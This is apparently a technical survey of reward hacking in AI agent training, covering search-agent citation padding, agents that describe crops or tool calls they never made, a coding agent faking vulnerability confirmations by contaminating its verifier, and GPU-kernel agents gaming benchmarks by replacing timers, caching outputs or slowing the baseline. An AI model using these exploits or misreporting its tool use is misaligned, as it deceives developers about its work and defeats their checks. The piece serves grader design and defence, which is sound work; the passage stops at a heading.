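An agent can score well on PoU's sensitivity reward by noticing whether a snippet is on topic. Suppose the agent is looking for a director's birth date and finds a snippet that lists her films but gives no date. It answers "yes", cites the snippet and writes down the date from memory. When the trainer replaces the snippet with a passage about gardening, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and the agent receives a reward of 0.90 even though the birth date in its answer didn't depend on the snippet.

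The answer-support score should catch this, since the cited text doesn't support the date, but that score has little weight late in training. A more demanding test would change the birth date in the snippet while keeping the snippet on topic, then check whether the agent's final answer changes too.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a related gap in agents that act instead of answering questions. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, agents were better at judging whether an action was justified than at investigating and acting properly. Some acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. The researchers caution that they measured whether the agent could see supporting evidence, not whether it relied on that evidence internally. If good judgment about evidence does not reliably carry over into action, a reward for good verdicts may not carry over into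 answers either.

### Lures reward a willingness to be convinced

The lures that the trainer inserts after a "no" can be false. An agent that recognised a false lure and kept its verdict would earn nothing, while a more gullible agent would earn a reward.

In PoU's defence, "yes" only means that the response was helpful. An agent could mark a passage as helpful and still check it against another source before answering. The correctness score also penalises the agent if a false passage leads it to a wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether PoU makes agents easier to mislead.

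*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies agents that receive plausible but corrupted results from web search, other language models and code execution. The agents relied on these results, although they often made additional calls, which may mean they had noticed something was wrong. A reward for being convinced by plausible text does not encourage such suspicion.

An agent can learn to respond to the wrong text even while it is rewarded for correct answers. In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues rewarded the agent both for correct answers and for responding specifically to passages that did not support the answer. The agent used irrelevant evidence in 45.3% of rollouts, compared with 12.4% for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. PoU's lures differ from these passages because they at least resemble useful evidence.

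### Gaming the evidence check

An agent can game a check on its process. *TACO* (2026) describes a method that asks the agent for its answer before and after a tool call and scores both answers. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the agent can give a remembered answer before the call and have it counted twice. The researchers observed this kind of hacking. If the reward is the later score minus the earlier one, the remembered answer earns 1 − 1 = 0.

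PoU's sensitivity reward is also a difference, so an agent gains nothing by making "yes" more likely by the same amount with the real and the altered evidence. Subtraction doesn't protect against behaviour that affects only one of the two terms. Under the subtraction in *TACO*, for example, an agent could in principle write a deliberately wrong guess before the call and the remembered answer afterwards.

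In PoU, an agent could increase its reward by padding its citations, because the trainer replaces only the cited snippets and rewards the resulting drop in the probability of "yes". Suppose two of five snippets give the director's birth date. If the agent cites only one of those two, the other remains, and the probability may fall only from 0.95 to 0.80, for a reward of 0.15. If it cites all five, nothing useful remains, and the probability may fall to 0.05, for a reward of 0.90. The citation reward is the same either way, and a longer list gives the support judge more text in which to find support. No part of the reward penalises unnecessary citations. Ma and colleagues do not report how many snippets their agents cite, so it's unclear whether this happened.

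Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found padding of this kind in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. Their model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each policy uses ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's authorisation level. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and determine which features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation's true score rises when it cites those features and falls when it cites others.

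Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact grader and with seven types of faulty grader, and recorded the true score throughout. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where a table entry has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

| Grader used for training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one policy rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
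| Language model that identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Exact, but unable to tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact, with 30% random errors per feature | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks for the relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
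| Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The grader in the last row is the closest to PoU's support score. Citing more features can only help an explanation pass, and the average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three settled the decision. If those three were the only relevant ones, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the F1 part of the true score is about 0.55, but this grader would give the explanation full marks. In the first run, the grader's score on policies held out from training ended at 0.940 while the true score dropped to 0.667, so a developer who saw only the grader's score would have thought training was going well.

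Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and various settings, and reproduced the direction of this result but not its size. In all ten repetitions, the grader in the last row produced a lower true score than the exact grader, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters and did not test search agents, so we can't predict from their figures how much PoU agents would pad.

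Padding may be a minor problem for search agents. Chen and colleagues expected their agent to retrieve too much and cite many sources for each claim, so they included the small penalty for each search. When they removed it, unsupported claims rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%. A developer using PoU could check for the loophole before training, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their graders, by scoring pairs of rollouts that differ only in how many unnecessary snippets they cite. If the padded rollout scores higher, the reward needs a penalty for irrelevant citations.

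## Invented tool use and tool calls made for show

Proof-of-Use tests what an agent does with evidence it actually retrieved. An agent may also describe a tool call it never made, or make a real call only because it is rewarded for making calls. Receipts can expose invented calls but not calls made for show, since those produce genuine receipts.

### Calls that never ran

Some of the clearest measurements come from visual agents, which answer questions about images. Many of the questions concern a small detail in a large image, so the agent can make a crop, an enlarged copy of one region. *CodeV* reports that Thyme, a visual agent that makes crops by writing code, called its visual tools in fewer than 10% of rollouts and often reasoned as if it had a crop when it had not made one.

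Thyme still got 82.7% of the questions right on V*, a benchmark of visual searches like these. Only 7.0% of cases had both a correct answer and a crop that showed something relevant. A grader that scores only the answer cannot detect when a correct answer lacks a relevant crop, and a person reading the transcript might take the description of a crop as evidence that the agent had looked.

An agent can also run one test and claim the result of another. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to find cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, flaws in a web application that let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The agent was supposed to test each suspected flaw before reporting it, but 17 of the 27 flaws it reported across 50 applications were false. Typically, the agent had fetched a page, seen its test script in the page's text and reported success,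 although no browser had run the script.

### Matching a claim to a record

To catch both kinds of false claim, a checker needs a record that the agent did not write, and it has to compare the claim with that record in some detail. Suppose the rainfall agent writes, "I ran a script on station B's records and got a total of 812 mm." With signed receipts like those described in the first section, a check could work as follows:

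1. The agent requests the script. The runtime gives the request an ID, runs the script, stores the input and output, and signs a receipt that includes the ID.
2. The agent attaches the ID to its sentence about the total.
3. The checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and confirms that the receipt belongs to this rollout.
4. The checker recalculates the hashes, to make sure nobody has changed the stored input or output.
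5. The checker reads the input to see whether the script used station B's records, and the output to see whether it contains 812.

An invented call fails at step 3, because there is no receipt. The coding agent's claim would reach step 5, because the agent could cite a genuine receipt for fetching the page. It would fail there because fetching a page does not run a script in a browser. A checker that only verified that the agent had tested something would accept the claim.

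A program can carry out steps 3 and 4 exactly. Step 5 is exact only if the agent makes its claim in a fixed form, such as a table with one field for the station and one for the total. If the agent writes ordinary prose, a person or another language model has to interpret the claim and may misread it. The agent could also learn to say less about how it got its results if the reward penalises unsupported claims. A developer could prevent this by requiring a receipt for every figure in the report.

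Even a perfect match doesn't show that the agent used or understood the output. Suppose the script prints 812 with a warning that two months of readings are missing. If the agent reports 812 mm as the total for the whole year, the claim still passes every step.

### Paying for calls

Developers sometimes reward tool calls because an agent trained only to give correct answers may stop using its tools. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepEyesV2* that this happened when they trained Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that reads text and images. At first the model occasionally wrote Python code, much of which did not run. Later it stopped writing code and answered after brief reasoning.

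Hong and colleagues then added a bonus for writing code, and the model began to produce code that worked. But as training continued, it settled into writing exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so such a block did nothing, but a runtime could still have issued a valid receipt for it.

The bonus came from an earlier agent whose only tool was cropping. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, had tried to discourage pointless calls by paying the bonus only for correct answers:

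reward = accuracy score + format score + tool bonus (only if the answer is correct and the agent made at least one crop)

They compared this with a bonus for any tool call and with no bonus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V* and on HR-Bench, a benchmark of very detailed images in two sizes.

| Reward | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
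| Bonus for any call | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus only for correct answers | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the agent soon stopped cropping. With a bonus for any call, it kept cropping at a low, steady rate. When the bonus depended on a correct answer, it gradually cropped more.

Making the bonus conditional added between 0.8 and 3.0 points. The much larger gap on HR-Bench between no bonus and either bonus is hard to interpret. The agent without a bonus did worse than the model did before training, when it scored 68.8 on the 4K images and 65.3 on the 8K images. Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on the same data that reasoned only in text, and it scored 75.4 and 60.8. Since an agent can reach 75.4 without cropping, the lack of crops probably does not explain the 53.4 scored by the agent without a bonus.

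The condition also leaves a loophole, because an agent that can answer a question without looking closely can make a useless crop, give the right answer and collect the bonus. In *DeepEyesV2*, the model learned to write empty code under the bonus from *DeepEyes*, which suggests that this is a problem in practice. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the bonus gives the agent no guidance about which tools to call.

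Hong and colleagues eventually dropped the bonus. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that used tools, keeping only those with a correct answer and code that ran without errors. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format, on questions that the original model rarely answered correctly without tools but could solve with them. The agent called tools less often as training went on, but it did not stop using them, and the number of calls still varied by question.

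### Rewarding what the tool returns

The training method in *CodeV* pays for the content of the tool's output:

reward = a × answer score + b × average tool score

A judge model gives each output a tool score based on whether it provides useful evidence for answering the question. The judge sees the question and the output, such as a crop, but not the agent's code or reasoning, so the agent can't raise its score by describing a poor crop persuasively. A crop is good enough if it shows one of several relevant objects, but it gets a low score if it includes so much of the picture that the object is barely visible.

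The weight b is smaller than a, so the answer still counts most. For questions that don't require a visual search, the tool score stays close to zero unless the agent does something clearly wrong, such as repeating a crop that has no effect. The agent therefore has no reason to crop the image when asked, say, how many people are in a photograph.

The next table compares the four rewards, using invented values of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the bonus or a relevant crop. It leaves out the format score.

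| Rollout | No bonus | Bonus for any call | Bonus only if correct | Reward for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, used a relevant crop | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, ignored a relevant crop | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, made an irrelevant crop | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, made no crop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, made an irrelevant crop | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward for content is higher for a relevant crop than for an irrelevant one. None of the four rewards depends on whether the agent used the crop.

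The researchers counted an answer as faithful if it was correct and GPT-4o judged that at least one of the agent's crops showed something mentioned in the question. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage that were also faithful.

| Agent | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |
| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
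| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |

(DeepEyes scores lower on V* here than in its own paper, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

Accuracy is again a poor guide to tool use, as it was for the medical agent in the previous section. CodeV and DeepEyes are equally accurate on V*, but CodeV's rate of faithful answers is 18 points higher. On the 4K images, Thyme has the highest accuracy and almost no faithful answers. Even CodeV made a relevant crop for fewer than one in five of its correct answers on the 8K images.

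The test measures almost the same thing as CodeV's training reward, although a different model is the judge. It is good evidence that the agent learned to crop the right places, which is what it was rewarded for doing.

The reward for content also improved accuracy a little. Averaged over several benchmarks, an agent trained on answers alone scored 51.2 on reasoning and 67.5 on perception. Adding the tool score raised these averages to 52.4 and 68.7 with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and to 54.2 and 69.7 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The choice of judge mattered about as much as having a tool score.

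The agent trained on answers alone eventually drifted towards reasoning only in text, even though it had first learned from examples of tool use. DeepEyesV2, however, kept using its tools after similar preparation and without a bonus. Differences in the training questions may explain this. For DeepEyesV2, Hong and colleagues kept only questions that the original model got right in at most two of eight attempts, whereas the CodeV researchers removed only those it got right more than 90% of the time.

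### Right crop, wrong reading

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether agents can tell what is in a crop. They let each agent make its first crop on a V* question, then replaced the returned image with either a crop centred on the object in question or a random crop that did not contain it. They checked whether the agent claimed to see the object in its next piece of reasoning. FaithTwI is the agent they trained themselves.

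| Agent | Claims to see the object when it is there | Claims to see it when it is not there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | −0.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 40.8 |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 11.4 |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 89.1 |

DeepEyes almost always reported that the object was visible, whatever the image contained. CodeV reported that it was not visible in 87.9% of the crops that showed it. Pixel-Reasoner was better than CodeV in this test at distinguishing crops that showed the object from those that didn't, although CodeV's rate of faithful answers on V* was twice as high. CodeV's reward covered only the choice of crop, and an agent can learn where to crop without learning to interpret the result.

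CodeV also denied seeing the object in 84.1% of its own crops that contained it, so the replacement images do not explain its denials. The denials may be less serious than they look, because the test covers only the agent's first response to its first crop, and some could reflect a habit of zooming in again before answering. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, CodeV crops the right area, denies seeing the object, zooms in again and then answers correctly.

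CodeV reacts to the images it receives. In the first section's tests with spoiled crops, its final answer rarely changed, but its reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for DeepEyes. CodeV would therefore score highly on a test that only counts changes in reasoning, even though the text it writes about an unaltered crop is often wrong.

### Questions that don't need the tool

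Tools made little difference to the accuracy of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV. All three agents called a tool on more than 94% of questions, but access to it raised accuracy by at most 3.0 points on V* and the 8K images, and sometimes lowered it.

To find out how this happens, Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes and tested the agent as it trained. Its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its claims about crops became less informative. At the start, it claimed to see the object in 51.7% of the crops that did not contain it, and by the end it did so in 100% of them. Their explanation is that the agent could answer many training questions from the whole picture. It then loses nothing by ignoring the crop, just as a search agent loses nothing by ignoring search results when it remembers the answer. As the agent improves, it can answer more of the questions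 without the crop.

Their remedy is to keep choosing questions for which a crop still helps. Before training on a question, they have the current model answer it several times with only the whole image, and several times with a correct crop added. They keep the question if

accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time from the whole image and 80% of the time with the crop, the difference is 0.5. Later in training, the model might get it right 75% of the time from the whole image, and the difference would shrink to 0.05. With δ set at, say, 0.2, the question would then drop out.

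This works only if the model answers without tools when it can. An agent that always crops gets little practice at answering directly, so its accuracy without the crop would be misleadingly low. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a bonus for correct answers without a tool call, the reverse of the bonus in *DeepEyes*. The agent can earn it only on questions where it has enough correct rollouts overall and enough correct rollouts without a tool.

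FaithTwI correctly answered 77.3% of the questions on the 8K images with its tool and 71.5% without it. This 5.8-point gain was the largest of any agent. FaithTwI still called the tool in 88.8% of rollouts at the end of training.

The choice of questions may not be the main reason the agent reads crops accurately, though. When Zhao and colleagues removed both the question selection and the bonus, the share of crops in which the agent correctly recognised whether the object was present fell only from 94.5% to 91.9%. When they instead removed the initial fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it fell to 51.9%, about as low as for DeepEyes. Some of those examples show an agent noticing that its first crop has missed the object and trying again. The run without selection also used questions that Zhao and colleagues had written about small details, so it does not rule out their explanation. Still, the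 results suggest that a few demonstrations of honest reading matter a lot.

### Records the agent can contaminate

All of these checks assume that the tool's output comes from the thing the agent was supposed to investigate. Lyu and colleagues studied a case where the agent could arrange the output itself. (Their system is called RECEIPT, but it does not issue signed receipts for tool calls.)

After finding that the coding agent's own judgment was unreliable, they set up a browser that signalled whenever it ran a script the agent had planted. This is a much better record than the agent's word. But the agent also had the application's source code, passwords and a command line on the server, and it found ways to produce the signal without finding a flaw. Lyu and colleagues divide these false successes into three classes:

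- State or source contamination: the agent alters the application's data or code through access that a real attacker would not have, then reports the result as a flaw.
- Verifier self-injection: the agent puts the script straight into the browser that the verifier is watching, without going through the application.
- Threat-model mismatch: the script runs, but not in a way that lets an attacker harm someone else. For example, it may run only in the attacker's own browser, or depend on an administrator whom the application trusts to add scripts.

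In each class, a script actually ran in a browser. A signed receipt for that event would be valid, but it would not show whether the application had a vulnerability.

RECEIPT therefore ignores what happened while the agent was exploring. The agent submits a demonstration of the flaw, and the verifier replays it in a new copy of the application, without the agent's earlier changes. The attacker's half of the demonstration runs on a separate machine that can reach the application only over the network, as an outsider would. The victim's half can contain only ordinary browser actions from a fixed list, such as clicking or filling in a form.

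The attacker's half starts with only the attacker's login, and the verifier changes the passwords of more privileged accounts so that any passwords the agent learned earlier no longer work. The verifier also creates a new secret code for every replay and accepts the demonstration only if a script in the victim's browser sends that code back. No language model takes part in the decision, and the same demonstration always goes through the same procedure.

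Lyu and colleagues added these protections one at a time and ran the agent on 27 applications.

| Check | Reports accepted | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal from the browser | 111 | 10 | 101 |
| + new copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 54 |
| + limits on the demonstration | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| + separate roles for attacker and victim | 14 | 14 | 0 |

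Replacing the agent's opinion with an objective signal doubled the number of real findings but raised the number of false ones from 6 to 101. A developer who looked only at the number of confirmed vulnerabilities would have seen a tenfold improvement. False reports disappeared only after all the protections were in place.

The number of real findings rose from 5 to 14 under the stricter checks. According to Lyu and colleagues, the agent that judged its own work often concluded too early that it had succeeded, and stopped looking. RECEIPT rejects a failed demonstration and returns feedback, so the agent can continue searching.

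On the full set of 50 applications, RECEIPT accepted 30 reports, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 30 were real. When the agent judged its own work, 10 of its 27 reports were real. Of RECEIPT's 30 findings, 24 were previously unknown, and the applications' maintainers had acknowledged 12 of those. With a sample of 30, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

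RECEIPT also misses many vulnerabilities. In tests on 45 application versions, each with a known flaw, it confirmed that flaw in 16, confirmed a different real flaw in 6, and found nothing in the other 23. Lyu and colleagues attribute the misses to the agent, which either overlooked the flaw or could not build a demonstration that the verifier would accept. They tested only one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6.

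RECEIPT can replay the result, so it does not need to establish how the agent found it. The vulnerability is real even if the agent guessed it and made every earlier tool call for show. By contrast, a correct answer about a picture does not show whether the agent looked at it. Replay also depends on correct setup. If people assign the attacker's role to a user whom the application trusts to add scripts, every replay will confirm a vulnerability that does not exist.

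## GPU kernels and performance code: checking that the submitted code did the timed work

Replaying a submission also works for code that is supposed to run faster, because a grader can run the code and time it. The usual task is to write GPU kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The agent receives a working program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write kernels that produce the same output in less time.

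Much of the research uses KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such programs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. The grader compares the output of the agent's code with PyTorch's output on the same input. If they match closely enough, it measures how long each takes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, turn these measurements into a reward for training:

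reward = correctness + correctness × speedup

Correctness is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the submission's, capped at 3. A correct submission that runs twice as fast as PyTorch therefore gets a reward of 3 (1 + 2), and the maximum is 4 (1 + 3).

### Correct and fast without a useful kernel

The simplest shortcut is to copy the PyTorch program. The output is correct and the speedup is about 1, so the agent gets a reward of 2, half the maximum, without writing a kernel. If the developer requires a kernel, the agent can write one and never call it. Liu and colleagues show a submission that does this and also skips the real computation when the program is in its default training mode, which inflates the measured speedup.

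An agent can also reuse a stored result. Graders run the same code many times because single timings are noisy. If every run has the same input, only the first requires computation. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tried this against an early version of their grader. Their cache made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for their legitimate reference solution.

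The timer is a third target. KernelBench's grader reads the time from an ordinary Python function, and submitted code can replace that function with one that always returns zero, which makes the measured speedup infinite. An agent can also slow down the PyTorch program that its code is compared against. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found the PyTorch model in memory and made it do extra matrix multiplications before each timed call, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Capping the speedup at 3 makes such a result less disruptive to training, but the agent would still get the maximum reward.

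### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, Sakana AI published a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs. Language models propose kernels, and an evolutionary search builds on the fastest correct ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those 186 and speedups of at least 50x for a few operations.

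Outside readers tested the kernels and could not reproduce some of the speedups. Within days, Sakana acknowledged in a statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases to avoid the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had since made its grader more robust.

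A follow-up paper from the company in September gave a better idea of the scale. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a later version of the system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, and the average speedup was 3.13. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, it fell to 1.49. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. (The 1.49 is not a corrected version of February's 1.52, since one is an average and the other a median, and they come from different runs.)

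Some of these loopholes were in the tasks themselves. METR had found problems in about 40 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so small that errors could pass as rounding, and in others the output hardly changed when the random input did. If every correct output is close enough to zero, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass, however well the developer protects the grader. Lange and colleagues responded with a new benchmark that tests each kernel on several input configurations and initial states, and measures its running time in more than one way.

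### Inputs, timers and library calls

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model to write CUDA kernels and built several protections into its environment. They compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs. They also removed training problems whose outputs were constant or nearly identical for different inputs, so that the model could not pass by returning a fixed answer.

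If the timing test repeats a single input, the submitted code can return a cached result, even when the correctness test uses random inputs. Zeng and colleagues therefore generate inputs at grading time, use different inputs for the correctness and speed tests, and change the input on every timed call.

Dai and colleagues protect the timer with file permissions that prevent the agent from editing the test and timing scripts. They also synchronize the GPU with the timer, because a program normally sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so a timer that stops too early measures only how long it took to send the work. They run each kernel a few times before timing it, then average repeated measurements.

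Even if file permissions protect the timing script on disk, the agent's code can replace the timing function in memory if it runs in the same process as the timer. Zhong and colleagues suggest checking that the timing function is intact or moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify.

Dai and colleagues also block calls to PyTorch's standard neural-network functions while the submission runs, so that the agent can't pass off library code as its own. The agent has no web search either, so it can't look up a finished kernel. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), the grader checks submissions before running them and rejects any that bypass the new kernel. It measures speed only after a submission has passed every correctness test.

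Researchers can also filter out library code afterwards. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest correct kernel in the archive. If they classified it as gaming or plain PyTorch, they went to the next fastest.

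A complete ban on library code would also exclude some good solutions. In one of the better submissions that Liu and colleagues show, the agent wrote its own kernels for most operations but used the library for a convolution. Nvidia has optimized convolution so heavily that a small model is unlikely to write a faster version.

With these protections in place, CUDA Agent wrote correct code for 98.8% of KernelBench tasks. On 96.8% of tasks, its code was also faster than torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that optimizes a program automatically before running it. Its correct solutions had an average speedup of 2.11 over torch.compile (geometric mean). Claude Opus 4.5 in the same environment beat torch.compile on 66.4% of tasks, with an average speedup of 1.46.

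It's hard to say how much the protections contributed, because Dai and colleagues' ablations removed the agent's interaction with the environment, the reward design, and two stages of training, but none of the protections. The reward ablation is still relevant to hacking. CUDA Agent earns −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if the correct kernel also takes over 5% less time than PyTorch, and 3 if it takes over 5% less time than torch.compile. With raw speedup as the reward instead, the agent beat torch.compile on only 60.4% of tasks.

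Dai and colleagues say they use fixed reward levels partly because raw speedups contain outliers and favor easy kernels. Fixed levels also mean that a fake hundredfold speedup receives no more reward than a real 10% speedup. However, a fake 10% speedup still receives the full reward of 3.

### Did the new kernel run?

Liu and colleagues' agents write kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language that resembles Python. AutoTriton, an earlier Triton agent, received no reward in training for submissions that lacked the marker declaring a Triton kernel. This rule was meant to prevent the use of library code, but an agent can satisfy it by writing a kernel it never calls. Liu and colleagues found reward hacking in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 submissions.

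The KernelGYM training environment uses a launch check. It records every Triton kernel that starts while the submission runs, in both training and evaluation modes, and treats a submission that launches none as incorrect. Like a tool receipt, this proof-of-use check relies on evidence from the software that starts the kernel, not from the agent.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the check and graded it with the check on. Its performance stopped improving after about 50 steps. The same model trained with the check kept improving for much longer. A 14-billion-parameter model was also trained with the check, and its rate of hacking on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3% during training. Its rate on Level 1 after training was 1.7%.

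These rates depend on what the check can detect. An agent can pass it by launching a trivial kernel and leaving the rest of the work to PyTorch, much as DeepEyesV2 earned its tool bonus with an empty block of code.

### How much of the work did it do?

Suppose a PyTorch program takes 100 ms and the agent replaces a step that takes 2 ms. Even if the new kernel took no time at all, the program would still need 98 ms, so it would run only 100/98 = 1.02 times faster. In general, if a kernel replaces a fraction f of the original running time and does that part s times faster,

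overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If an agent replaces code that accounts for a fraction f of a program's running time, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − f), however fast the new code is. To make the program 1.2 times faster, the agent has to replace code that accounts for more than a sixth of the running time.

Liu and colleagues call it lazy optimization when an agent replaces only a minor step. In their example, the agent's kernel for a simple sum accounted for 0.014% of the submission's GPU time. In the better submission with the library convolution, the agent's kernels accounted for 86.15%, but a check that the agent's kernels launched accepts both submissions.

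To discourage lazy optimization, they use a profiler, a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes, and add the result to the reward:

runtime share = time in the agent's kernels / total GPU time

reward = correctness × (1 + speedup + runtime share)

The table applies this to a program that takes 100 ms in PyTorch. The submissions are hypothetical, and all of them produce correct output.

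| Submission | Running time | Basic reward | With launch check | With launch check and runtime share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a kernel but never calls it | 100 ms | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces 2 ms of work with a 1 ms kernel | 99 ms | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Replaces 90 ms of work with 90 ms of new kernels | 100 ms | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Replaces 90 ms of work with 45 ms of new kernels | 55 ms | 2.82 | 2.82 | 3.64 |

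The launch check detects only the unused kernel. The runtime share doubles the gap between the lazy submission and the useful one, from 0.81 to 1.62, but it also gives 0.90 to kernels that perform most of the program's computation without saving time. This may help early in training by directing the agent to the slow parts of the program, but it doesn't reward speed.

An agent might seem able to earn more by making its own kernels slower, since that increases their share of the runtime. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents this, and the arithmetic supports them up to the cap. If R is PyTorch's running time, L is the time the submission spends on library operations, and K is the time it spends in its own kernels, then

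speedup + runtime share = (R + K) / (L + K)

As long as L is smaller than R, this falls when K rises, so slowing the kernels down costs the agent reward.

Once the speedup exceeds the cap, making the kernels faster lowers the reward. In the example, kernels that take 23.3 ms give a speedup of 3, a runtime share of 70% and a reward of 4.70. If the agent cuts their time to 9 ms, the real speedup rises to 5.3, but the reward drops to 4.47 because the speedup term stays at 3 and the runtime share falls to 47%. This should not matter often at present, since current models rarely exceed the cap, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose it.

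They also use the runtime share to filter the training data. They discard every submission with a share below 30%, keep every one above 40%, and keep a proportion of those in between. But a very good kernel can also have a low share, because the profiler measures the share after the agent has sped up the work. If an agent replaces 50 ms of a 100 ms program with a 10 ms kernel, the program takes 60 ms and runs 1.67 times faster, but the kernel's share is only 17%, so the filter would discard the submission. Measuring how much of the original running time the kernel replaced would avoid this problem, although the grader would have to work out which operations each kernel replaced.

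Even so, adding the profiling reward and the filter substantially raised the share of submissions that were at least 1.2 times faster than PyTorch. Liu and colleagues had first tried to fix an instability in training, which made progress smoother but did not raise that share. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 submissions that were correct and reached each speedup. The trained models are called Dr. Kernel.

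| Model | At least 1× PyTorch | At least 1.2× PyTorch | At least 1× torch.compile | At least 1.2× torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | not given | not given |
| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion parameters | 46.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion parameters | 49.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 3.6 |

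AutoTriton often matched PyTorch's speed but seldom beat it by much, as expected from lazy optimization. The Dr. Kernel models reached the higher speedup far more often, but most of their advantage disappears when the baseline is torch.compile. The same is true of the larger commercial models. A real speedup over a slow baseline may therefore have little practical value, and none of these checks addresses the developer's choice of baseline.

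CUDA Agent's results against torch.compile aren't directly comparable with Dr. Kernel's, although they look far better. CUDA Agent is a much larger model, and its score for each task comes from the best solution it found in up to 200 turns. Dr. Kernel had three turns in this comparison.

### Timing the function the library calls

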